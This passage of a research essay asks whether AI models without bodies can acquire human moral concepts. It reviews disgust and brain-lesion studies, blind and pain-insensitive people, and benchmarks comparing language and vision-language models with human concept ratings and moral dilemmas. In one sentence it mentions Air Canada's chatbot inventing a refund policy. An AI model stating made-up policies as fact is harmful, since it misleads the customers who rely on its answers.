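The effects in the last column are on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. In a further analysis of individual participants, Ghelfi and colleagues did find that the bitter drink led to significantly harsher judgements than water. Among people who had not guessed any part of the hypothesis, the average was 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water. But it was 72.2 after the sweet drink, so disgust is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps drinking anything with a flavour makes people slightly harsher, or the difference is due to chance.

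Ghelfi and colleagues found no sign that conservatives were more sensitive to the bitter drink, although only 162 participants were conservative. The six stories were also a rather poor measure, since people who judged one misdeed harshly often didn't judge the others harshly. This could hide a small effect, but hardly one as large as Eskine's group reported. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* lists only this replication attempt and classifies it as failed.

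#### Purity, pain and germs

According to theories that tie purity to nausea, disgust should most strongly affect judgements of impure acts, such as incest or eating a pet. Landy and Goodwin found no difference in disgust's effect between these acts and other offences. Ghelfi and colleagues looked separately at the two purity stories and found no increase compared with water and the sweet drink.

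Individual experiments sometimes suggest the opposite. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had participants judge offences with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In one experiment, participants in the vomit group recommended harsher punishments for purity offences than for others, while those in the ice water group punished the other offences more harshly. But in the other experiment, ice water produced the most severe judgements overall. If plain discomfort has at least as much influence as disgust, the results provide little evidence of a special link between disgust and morality.

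People find some immoral acts disgusting. Mancini (2025) notes in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* that several studies connect disgust most closely with purity violations. Landy and Goodwin describe evidence that people make the facial expression of disgust when someone treats them unfairly, though other researchers think these people may be deliberately signalling disapproval. In such cases, the moral judgement may come before the bodily reaction. If it does, an AI could learn to make the judgement without the reaction.

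Exposure to germs may also explain part of the link between disgust and moral judgement. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, researchers asked people about events that were disgusting, immoral, both or neither. People were disgusted by a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets but considered it a good act. Once the researchers separated immorality from exposure to germs, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. The two judgements were significantly related for only 5.5% of participants, and about 5% would be expected by chance.

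When disgust and beliefs about harm conflict, beliefs about harm seem to matter more to moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which participants read about people who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm predicted their moral judgements better than their feelings of disgust and sympathy did. Similarly, whether people thought it wrong to spit into a napkin at a dinner party depended more on whether they believed it affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it.

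### Left-handers and right-handers

A drink or a bad smell lasts a few minutes, which might be too brief to change a concept that a person has built up over many years. A better test would compare people whose bodies have differed all their lives. The psychologist Daniel Casasanto has reported that right-handers tend to link "good" with the right side and left-handers with the left. This is probably because people find it easier to act on the side of their better hand.

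Left-handers' preference for the left must have some source other than language. English and many other languages favour the right, as in "my right-hand man", and left-handers hear the same phrases as everyone else.

But Casasanto's finding is about where people imagine good things to be. A left-handed and a right-handed juror may picture innocence on different sides and still agree on who is innocent. In Barsalou's terms, their simulations of "good" differ in a detail that does not affect which acts they count as good. Even if every later experiment confirmed Casasanto's result, it would show that a body can affect a moral concept without changing what the concept covers. Lacking the left-right association would not affect an AI's conduct in any way that matters.

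### Moral judgement after brain damage

Brain damage can change a person's emotions for much longer than any laboratory experiment can. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain, has an important role in emotion. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues asked patients with vmPFC damage about moral dilemmas. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man to his death in its path. Pushing him is called the utilitarian option because it saves the most lives.

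The patients were more likely than other people to choose it, as *How does morality work in the brain?* reports. But damage to this region doesn't remove moral judgement in general. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients usually answer as other people do unless a dilemma involves causing someone serious bodily harm with their own hands. They judge tax fraud normally, for example.

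People sweat slightly when something upsets them, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so researchers can measure this bodily response as a change in skin conductance. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes research in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to these dilemmas were less willing to endorse harming one person to benefit others. The patients showed no such response before endorsing the harm. The review concludes that emotions seem to cause at least some moral judgements.

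The patients have lost part of their brain, but their skin, heart and stomach still work. The damaged region may normally recognise pushing the man as terrible and cause the sweating, so the sweat would only be a sign of a judgement already made. Alternatively, a person might need the body's alarm reaction to see what is wrong with the act. To find out whether the bodily reaction matters by itself, researchers would have to block it in people with healthy brains.

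Loss of emotion also doesn't explain everything these patients do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Accepting even a low offer therefore leaves the second player better off than refusing it. If the patients simply had weaker feelings, they should accept more low offers than other people do, but *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that they reject more. One difference between this game and trolley questions is that players win or lose real money, whereas people answering the questions only say what somebody ought to do.

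The patients also tend to judge acts by their results more than by the intentions behind them, so a person who tries to poison a colleague and fails may seem less guilty to them than to others. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* partly attributes both this and their answers to the trolley dilemma to difficulty considering things beyond what they currently perceive. On this account, they may push the man because they can't properly imagine what it would be like afterwards. Hu and Jiang (2014) agree that the region is critical for resolving moral dilemmas but note that its precise function is still unclear. They propose, in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, that it regulates emotions.

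Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. This region is best known for memory, but it also helps people imagine scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people. They refused to harm even one person, and their skin responses were stronger than normal. Both groups of patients fit the rule that people who react more strongly are less willing to cause harm, which supports the view that emotion influences how people weigh one life against several. Nobody in either group had lost the idea that killing is bad, and without that idea they would have seen no conflict in the dilemmas.

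The age at which brain damage happens may be more important for an AI's upbringing. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and neighbouring areas before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, indifference to future consequences and repeated failure to learn from correction. A child with such damage has to learn what other people consider wrong without the undamaged brain that an adult patient had while growing up.

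This is probably the best evidence that emotion helps people acquire morality, and it fits Sotala's account, in which children learn moral concepts through praise and scolding. A child who is unmoved by either will learn little from them. However, it is hard to tell from bad behaviour alone whether these young patients never acquired the concepts or acquired them and failed to act on them. The evidence also concerns the brain's ability to use reward and punishment, which a computer program can have without a body, as the Atari program did.

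### People born unable to feel pain

A few people are born with congenital insensitivity to pain and can break a bone or touch a hot stove without feeling pain. If people understand another person's injury by reliving their own memories of pain, others' injuries should mean much less to people who have no such memories.

The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested patients who had never felt pain, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in physicians, summarises the results. When the patients saw other people in pain, the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula became active, as they did in people who feel pain normally. These regions also respond when people feel pain themselves, and researchers have often taken their activity as a sign that an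 observer shares the other person's suffering.

Emotional empathy, meaning how strongly a person tends to be moved by what others feel, may partly explain the patients' response. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire, and patients with higher scores had more activity in the vmPFC and part of the cingulate cortex when they observed pain. In another experiment with pictures of faces in pain, Danziger's group found a similar relation in a different part of the cingulate cortex. So a patient who has never felt pain may still understand that someone is suffering by responding to their distress.

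People who feel no pain have still been frightened, sad and lonely, and can recognise from a scream that someone else feels as bad as that or worse. They also grow up among people who constantly tell them to be careful. For them, pain may be like Harnad's zebra, which a learner can recognise by combining other things it knows.

The patients' brain activity does not prove that they knew how much an injury hurt, because the anterior insula responds to many events that a person finds important or unpleasant. They would presumably find an injury hardest to judge when the victim shows no distress. Most people can guess how a paper cut between the fingers feels without seeing the victim's face because they have had one, but a person born unable to feel pain has to rely on what others have told them.

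These experiments also measured reactions to pain and did not ask participants whether hurting someone is wrong. Still, if a person who has never felt pain can be distressed by someone else's, the concept of harm probably does not require having felt pain. That experience may mainly help people judge others' pain accurately. Such accuracy is valuable for an AI that looks after people, and the AI might need a lot of information about injuries to make up for its lack of experience.

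The comparison with an AI is limited because people with this condition lack only one kind of bodily experience, while a chatbot lacks all of them. These people can use fear to understand pain because they have felt fear. We cannot tell from the experiments whether a learner with no feelings could also understand pain.

### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is far from morality, but it is the clearest test of how much a learner can get from other people's descriptions. Unlike shape, which people can partly learn by touch, colour can be perceived only by sight, so people blind from birth must learn about it entirely from what others tell them.

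Blind people learn a great deal about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers who study abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours can be arranged in a circle. They can also reason about the causes and effects of colours. They learn some subtler associations too. Sighted people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life think so too, but less strongly.

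Even the emotions people associate with colours do not seem to depend on seeing those colours normally. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with and without red-green colour blindness connected colours with very similar emotions, whether they were shown patches of colour or only the names. The researchers concluded that people probably make these connections through language and general knowledge.

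According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026), blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of objects where colour has no function. This pattern makes sense if blind people infer much of what they know about colour. Someone who understands that a stop sign must catch a driver's attention has a reason to expect all stop signs to share a striking colour, but cannot work out the colour of a particular person's car this way.

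*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) summarises a study in which Kim and colleagues found other gaps by asking blind and sighted people to compare animals by appearance. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group thought that a bear is bigger than a cow. People often mention that elephants are huge but seldom compare a bear with a cow, so blind people may learn about the large differences from descriptions but not the small ones. In an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

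That last difference is perhaps the most important for an AI's moral concepts. A person can know that things share a feature without using it to group them. An AI might correctly answer that an insult hurts, then ignore the hurt when deciding which of two messages to send. A test that asks only factual questions would miss this.

Brain imaging suggests that blind and sighted people can also reach similar knowledge in different ways. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which participants judged how similar the colours associated with different words are. The similarity of the colours affected activity in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related regions of blind people. Barsalou's theory would predict the result in sighted people. But blind participants could do the task too, so re-running visual experiences can't be the only way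 to know about colour.

Even sighted people may not rely on vision to understand some apparently visual words. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted participants made fine distinctions between words such as "flash" and "sparkle". There were no especially large differences between the two groups anywhere in the cortex. In sighted people, early visual areas were at or below their resting level of activity. If people can distinguish a flash from a sparkle without re-running the sight of either, they may not need to re-run nausea or pain every time they think about cruelty.

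*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also suggests that touch substitutes for some of what sight would provide. This makes blind people a weaker comparison for a system that learns only from text. A blind child who hears that an elephant is as big as a room already knows how big a room is from walking around in one.

Blindness can affect social understanding more directly. Sak-Wernicka (2015), in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, tested how well blind and sighted adults recognised the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people in natural conversations. The groups differed in the mental states they recognised, but not in their ability to reason about other minds. Sak-Wernicka attributed the difference to the information available to them. A blind listener who understands sarcasm can still sometimes miss it, for example,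 because they can't see the speaker roll her eyes. A camera might fix the equivalent problem in an AI, and a humanoid body would add little.

Blind people can learn about colour this well because sighted people talk about it. A community where everyone had always been blind would have no word for red. Somebody has to have the experience, but others can learn much of the concept from them. Similarly, an AI can draw on descriptions by billions of people who have felt pain, hunger and shame. But people rarely describe what they expect every listener to know already, and they may leave out how an ordinary body feels most often of all.

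## Which human concepts models recover from text and pictures

If people leave too much about the body out of their writing, a model trained only on text should have different concepts from ours wherever the body matters. Researchers have looked for such differences by giving models the same tests as people.

### How researchers compare concepts

The simplest method is a rating test. People rate words on a scale, for example by how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it, and a model rates the same words. A correlation then measures how well the two sets of ratings agree. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Pearson's correlation uses the ratings themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order.

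In property generation, people or models list whatever comes to mind for a word, rather than rating it on something the researchers chose. Researchers then sort the answers by type. In one set of instructions, the sample answers for "sympathy" are "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A hug is a sensorimotor property because people see and feel it, friends are a social property, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only an association. Researchers count how often each type comes up for each word and correlate the counts for people and models. If both mention feelings often for "grief" and rarely for "theory", the correlation for internal states is high.

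Neither method directly shows which things a learner treats as alike, which is what a concept consists of here. Representational similarity does. Each word becomes a list of numbers, such as its ratings for touch and taste, and the distance between two words a and b is

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Researchers calculate this distance for every pair of words, once from the human ratings and once from the model's, and then correlate the two lists of distances. With Spearman's correlation and no ties, the result is

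ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and δ is the difference between a pair's rank in the human list and its rank in the model's.

In this invented example, people rate three words from 0 to 5, first for touch and then for sensations inside the body. They give "slap" 4 and 4, "insult" 1 and 4, and "invoice" 1 and 0. A model gives "slap" 4 and 4, "insult" 0 and 1, and "invoice" 0 and 0.

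| Pair | Distance for people (rank) | Distance for the model (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Slap and insult | 3.0 (1) | 5.0 (2) |
| Insult and invoice | 4.0 (2) | 1.0 (1) |
| Slap and invoice | 5.0 (3) | 5.7 (3) |

Two pairs differ by one rank and the third doesn't differ, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. People put the insult closest to the slap, since both hurt, while the model puts it closest to the invoice. If this model had to judge whether someone was harmed, it might overlook the insult. The separate rating correlations are higher, at 1 for touch and about 0.7 for inner sensations, so they make this problem harder to see.

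### Ratings of feelings, senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of words with those of four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from text and images. The human ratings came from two collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through movements of five parts of the body and through six senses, including interoception (sensing the state of one's own body, as in hunger or a racing heart). Xu and colleagues used all 5,553 Glasgow words to compare the Glasgow qualities, and the 4,442 words that appear in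 both collections to compare the senses and movements.

When researchers gave ChatGPT the Lancaster instructions, it kept replying that it had no biological body and couldn't experience anything. They therefore asked it how strongly humans experience each word. The answers show what the model has learned about human experience, so a high score isn't evidence that the model feels anything.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives these correlations with people for the two OpenAI models:

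| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor qualities (median of 7) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movements (median of 11) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced by moving the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The models' answers matched people's most closely on how good or bad they find things, which is closer to morality than anything else in the table. GPT-3.5, which was trained without pictures, did nearly as well on this as GPT-4. The Google models' answers also matched people's less closely on senses and movements than on other qualities. Representational similarity gave much the same result. For the OpenAI models, it was slightly lower for the senses than for other qualities and far lower for movements. For the Google models, it was far lower for both.

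People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as another person would. They found no credible evidence that GPT-4 did worse than a person on any of the seven non-sensorimotor qualities, on four of the six senses, or on movement for two of the five body parts. The other three models fell short on every sense and on movement for every body part. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 did as well as a person on interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

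GPT-4 has no body, but it could judge which words name things people feel inside their bodies about as well as another person could. This matters for moral concepts because feeling sick with guilt or tense with fear is interoception. However, individual people's ratings varied a lot, so this was a fairly easy standard to meet.

Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been the weakest area either because people rarely describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. In either case, a robot could plausibly acquire the missing knowledge. But that knowledge is probably not important for morality, since someone can tell that theft is wrong without knowing how much the torso contributes to lifting a suitcase.

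Images seem to have helped with vision and the dimensions people relate to it. Xu and colleagues ranked the 18 rated dimensions by how closely people's ratings on each were related to their ratings for sight. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions closer to sight, and this closeness accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 26% for Gemini over PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch, perhaps because someone who has seen a pineapple can guess how it feels.

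The improvement is hard to attribute to the images alone, because OpenAI has not published everything else that changed between its two models, and a bigger or better-trained model might have improved without pictures. Interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, was among the dimensions that improved most, although photographs rarely show internal sensations such as nausea. The analysis counted interoception as closely related to sight because it ignored whether the relation was positive or negative, and words for things people feel strongly inside the body presumably often name things they can't see.

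Xu and colleagues also point out that a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Even if text contains most of what people learn through their bodies, a learner with a body might need far less data to learn it. This would be an argument that a body makes learning more efficient, which is weaker than arguing that an AI could not form the concepts without one.

### What models list when the question is open

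A model may contain the information that people feel guilt in the stomach and still not mention it when guilt comes up. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with 21 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its first experiment repeated a study in which people had listed properties of 296 abstract German nouns. It used English translations of 293 of them, leaving out two duplicates and a noun that served as an example. Each model listed four properties per noun, usually in ten separate runs, and another model sorted the answers into the four types.

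For two independent groups of people, Chlapanis and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.97. No model came anywhere near that:

| | All four types | Internal states and emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement between groups of people | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.390 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.258 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.163 |

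The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other internal states. They mentioned sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but often for different nouns. They resembled each other much more than people, even though different companies had built them. Size didn't help. Qwen3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost matched the best model, while a model with 120 billion parameters came second to last.

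In the second experiment, models gave five clues for each of 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions, so that a partner could guess the word. The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.33 in the main text and 0.36 in the appendix, compared with about 0.91 between groups of people. For concrete words, the models ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, while groups of people agreed at 0.92 or more. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But even the best model was far from human on concrete words too, so part of the gap may come from a general difference in how people and models make lists.

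The human figures are also a demanding standard, because they compare one group's average answers with another's. One person's list of four words for "justice" would match the average much less closely. A model that answers ten times is still a single participant, and it may repeat itself where different people would draw on different experiences. Collecting more answers from the same model hardly helps. Going from ten runs to a hundred raised a small model's correlation only from about 0.31 to 0.32.

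Errors in sorting the answers are a less serious concern, because the overall correlations changed by only about 0.01 on average when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models. The sorting model agreed with a human expert on 67% of the answers, compared with 77% agreement between two people in the original study.

#### The same models on a rating test

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. The ratings, from 1 to 7, measured agreement with statements like "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. Agreement between groups of people is given as about 0.89 in the main text, which leaves a modest gap, but as 0.78 in the appendix, which would leave almost none.

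There is no separate result for morality, which the appendix averages with related dimensions such as emotion and thought. On this combined measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.787. Even the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.588, although its ratings for the senses had no useful relation to people's. So learning which words people connect with feeling and morality apparently takes a smaller model than learning which ones they connect with taste or colour. However, the average could still hide a weak morality score.

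On the senses, several newer models came close to people, with correlations up to 0.89. Movement remained difficult, as it had been for the models Xu and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation for self-motion was only 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

#### What happens inside the model

The low scores on open lists could mean that a model doesn't represent feelings at all when it writes a list. To check, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two versions of Google's Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then see which words activate each feature.

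For most of the 14 dimensions, the activity of at least one feature in the model correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8. This activity was measured just before the model listed properties, so the model had at least some of the relevant information at that point. Some features matched human ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

They then repeated the first experiment with the smaller Gemma model while holding individual features at a high value, a method called steering. Steering the feature for internal states increased the share of such properties by 9.4%, and steering the social feature increased social properties by 14.7%. This suggests that the features influence what the model lists. Steering doesn't close the gap with people, because it increases one type of answer whether or not that type suits the word. The features also match their labels only loosely. According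 to automatic descriptions, one feature that tracked self-motion responds to forceful or momentous events, and one for social content responds mainly to family relationships.

### Why the two tests disagree

A rating question specifies which aspect of a concept the model should consider. When asked how strongly "eviction" relates to emotion, the model can draw on what people have written about losing their homes. When asked for four things that come to mind, it has to choose from thousands of words, and it may settle on "tenant" and "court" because they often appear near "eviction". A person might think of fear, or of a family on the pavement with their furniture. Chlapanis and colleagues similarly attribute the excess of word associations to training on text prediction. The results resemble those of Connolly's study, in which blind people could name the colours of fruit but did not sort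 fruit by colour.

The open list is probably the more relevant test for moral concepts. A landlord who asks a chatbot to write an eviction notice will not ask it to rate the tenant's distress from 1 to 7, so the model has to identify the distress as important without being asked about it.

Still, listing words is different from making a moral judgement. A model that lists "tenant" and "court" may well point out, when writing the letter, that a family with a baby would lose its home in January. To find out whether models overlook harm, researchers have to give them situations and see what they decide.

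If models have the knowledge but don't bring it up, a simple remedy might be to ask for it. A company could train its chatbot to consider how everyone involved would feel before it answers, which would cost far less than giving it a body. But Chlapanis and colleagues think that larger models and better training on text probably won't close the gap, and that it may take new training methods or designs. Their experiments measured spontaneous lists, though, and did not test whether a reminder to think of feelings would make models' lists or decisions more like people's.

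### Whether pictures help with abstract words

Many people now use models that accept pictures as well as text. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, an early comparison by Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández in 2021 found that training on images brought models closer to people for pairs of concrete words but offered little benefit for abstract ones.

A photograph can show a slap more easily than an injustice. If a picture shows one child with a large slice of cake and another with a small one, the division may look unfair, but the child with the small slice may have already had one or asked for less. A caption could explain this, but then the model would be learning about fairness mostly from the caption.

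*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared models that are more alike: two text-only Llama models and the vision-language models Meta built from them by adding an image component and training further. All the models answered the same written questions, without pictures, from seven standard tests on subjects such as school science, physical common sense and social situations. Roy and colleagues measured how concrete each question was by averaging human concreteness ratings for its words.

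The smaller vision-language model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, and its text-only counterpart answered 68.0%. For the larger pair, the figures were 85.5% and 78.8%. The models trained on images did better at every level of concreteness, and their advantage was largest on the most concrete questions. They also had more parameters and further training, so some of the gain may not come from the images.

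Roy and colleagues also mapped the models' representations of single words in two dimensions and measured how tightly words of similar concreteness clustered. The vision-language models had tighter clusters at every level of concreteness. Roy and colleagues write that the effect was largest for the most concrete words, but in their table the measure of spread fell by 0.10 for those words in both pairs of models, and by 0.12 and 0.11 for the most abstract words. Such maps can distort distances, so these figures aren't strong evidence, but they don't support the idea that pictures change only concrete words.

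*The Grounding Gap* allows another rough comparison, which Chlapanis and colleagues do not make themselves. Their 21 models included versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without vision:

| Correlation with people | Qwen3 4B, text | Qwen3 4B, vision | Qwen3 8B, text | Qwen3 8B, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lists, 293 abstract nouns | 0.314 | 0.295 | 0.373 | 0.273 |
| Clues, 236 abstract words | 0.218 | 0.186 | 0.317 | 0.224 |
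| Ratings, 751 nouns | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.517 |

The vision versions did worse every time. On the sensory ratings, where pictures ought to help most, the 8B model's score fell from 0.807 to 0.300. The versions probably differ in other ways too, so the pictures may not have caused the drop. Still, a model that learns from images can end up further from human concepts than a similar model that learned from text.

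Other researchers have looked for abstract concepts in vision transformers, a common type of network for processing images. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Naber and colleagues found that sets of images for related abstract nouns do lie near each other somewhat more than chance would predict. But Tater and colleagues found these neighbourhoods unstable. The networks also seemed to separate abstract from concrete concepts, but simple statistics of the images largely explained it. For instance, a network might appear to recognise freedom when it has only picked up on the wide blue skies in pictures of it. (This example is illustrative.)

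*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) gives some evidence that vision models and language models organise meanings in similar ways, even when each has learned from only one kind of data, and that their agreement reflects fine differences in human judgements. This fits Cannell's view that good learners converge. If the same held for moral concepts, pictures would mostly confirm what a model could learn from text. But the study does not establish whether the two kinds of model agree as closely on words like "freedom" and "justice" as they do on "dog" and "chair".

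### Whether text already carries the grounding

These tests measure whether models organise concepts as people do. Some philosophers would say that a model with a perfect score could still lack something essential, because its internal states may not be about anything in the world. Harnad raised this problem for symbols. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have raised it again for vectors, the long lists of numbers that language models use, and call it the vector grounding problem.

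*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes and argues against Mollo and Millière's view that a language model might be able to pick out particular things in the world without a body. Mollo and Millière call this ability referential grounding and consider it central among the five kinds of grounding they distinguish. They suggest that training on human feedback can give a model's internal state a function that involves the world. For example, raters might mark a chatbot down whenever it calls a poisonous mushroom safe. The internal state that prevents this mistake then has the function of picking out mushrooms that are actually poisonous, even though the chatbot has never encountered one. Mollo and Millière think that predicting text alone may even be enough in some limited domains, where researchers have found internal states that track features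 of the world.

If human feedback can ground a model's concepts, a chatbot's concept of harm could be about real injuries, because human raters have corrected its advice with real injuries in mind. The chatbot would get this grounding through people, much as a blind person learns about red from people who can see.

Floridi and colleagues reply that this grounding is only secondhand. When someone writes that snow is white, they have usually seen snow, and other people can ask them to justify the claim. A model learns only that people write such sentences. Any link between its internal states and snow depends on writers who have seen snow, so Floridi and colleagues think the model circumvents the grounding problem without solving it. They compare the model to Poe's raven, which can repeat "Nevermore" without understanding it, although they grant that the model's repetition is far more sophisticated.

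They also give a formal test of when a model's answer is sound. For a person in situation h, they write this as

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A model's answer is sound if every claim a reader would take from it is one that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable human sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy, because the company's documents contained no such policy.

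This test does not require the model to have any grounding of its own. A model could pass it for every question about who gets hurt and how badly, if human writing covers the subject well enough. Floridi and colleagues accept that ungrounded models can be useful sources within such limits, but they expect failures outside those limits because a model with no contact with the world cannot check a plausible sentence against the facts.

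Others think relations among internal states can be enough for meaning. Floridi and colleagues cite Piantadosi and Hill, who argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning because a concept depends partly on its role among other concepts. On this view, a model that connects harm to injury, blame, apology and compensation in the right ways already has much of the concept of harm. Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, offer a general theory of meaning that extends beyond humans and apply it to language models. Floridi and colleagues object that the roles of human concepts depend on experience and on holding each other to account. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also considers the vector grounding problem unsolved, because representations lead only to other representations, like the entries in Harnad's dictionary.

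This dispute also makes it harder to argue that a body would solve the problem. Floridi and colleagues think that cameras, microphones and current robots don't provide grounding either, because a robot still processes digital data and lacks the kind of experience people have. They leave open whether a future robot could be grounded. One could object that a human brain also receives only nerve signals, never the snow itself, so it isn't obvious why nerve signals should count and pixels shouldn't. But if pixels count because snow causes them, it is harder to explain why sentences shouldn't, since snow also causes people to write about it. Anyone defending the need for a body on these grounds would have to show that a sensor's direct connection to the world provides something that a connection through human writers does not.

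## Moral choices when a model sees or enters the scene

If a body helps a learner partly by putting it in the middle of events, a model without one might choose more like a person when it sees the scene. For example, a model that associates "eviction" with "tenant" and "court" might notice a family's distress if it saw them on the pavement with their furniture. In 2026, three groups of researchers published tests that present moral situations to models in pictures as well as words.

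### The same dilemma as text, caption and picture

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas drawn in the style of a simple video game. Their test, Moral Dilemma Simulation, has 84,240 samples, which a program generated from 23 dilemmas by varying details such as how many people would die, who they are, and whether the decision-maker would benefit.

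The models faced each dilemma in three modes and could answer only yes or no. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it received a picture of the scene with the same description printed inside. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the printed words, then answered using only what it had written.

A picture might change a model's answer because it adds details to the bare description or because it is visual. Caption mode helps to separate these reasons, since a caption adds details in words. If answers change between text and caption, the added context is probably responsible. Yang and colleagues attribute changes that appear only between caption and image to vision itself.

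In dilemmas about numbers, captions had little effect on the models' choices, but images had a large one. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when acting would save one person and kill ten to about 0.6 when it would save ten and kill one. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA-v1.6-34B's probability of acting went from near 0.1 in text mode to near 1.0 with images, even when acting would kill ten people to save one.

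LLaVA's result may have little to do with morality. The numbers had little effect on its answers in text mode either. In the example dilemmas about numbers that Yang and colleagues print, "yes" always means acting, so a model that tends to answer yes to questions about pictures would produce the same result.

Images also changed two other influences on the models' choices. In text mode, having to harm someone as a means of saving others lowered LLaMA's odds of acting by about a third, but this effect disappeared with images. Standing to gain from the act lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by about 16% in text mode but raised them by about 58% with images.

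Pictures don't always cause these changes. Gemini-2.5-flash responded to the numbers about as well with images as with text, and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models was more consistent than the smaller one. Yang and colleagues suspect that companies do most of their safety training on text, and think training aimed at images could reduce the problem.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from seeing the scene. In image mode, the model has to read the dilemma from the picture, while in the other two modes it gets the dilemma as ordinary text. On the dilemmas about numbers, every model could copy the printed words with at least 95% similarity to the original, but copying a sentence is easier than using it to weigh lives. The researchers could have checked this by showing the picture next to a typed dilemma, or by showing an image of the words alone, but they did neither.

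### Whether a changed answer is a less human one

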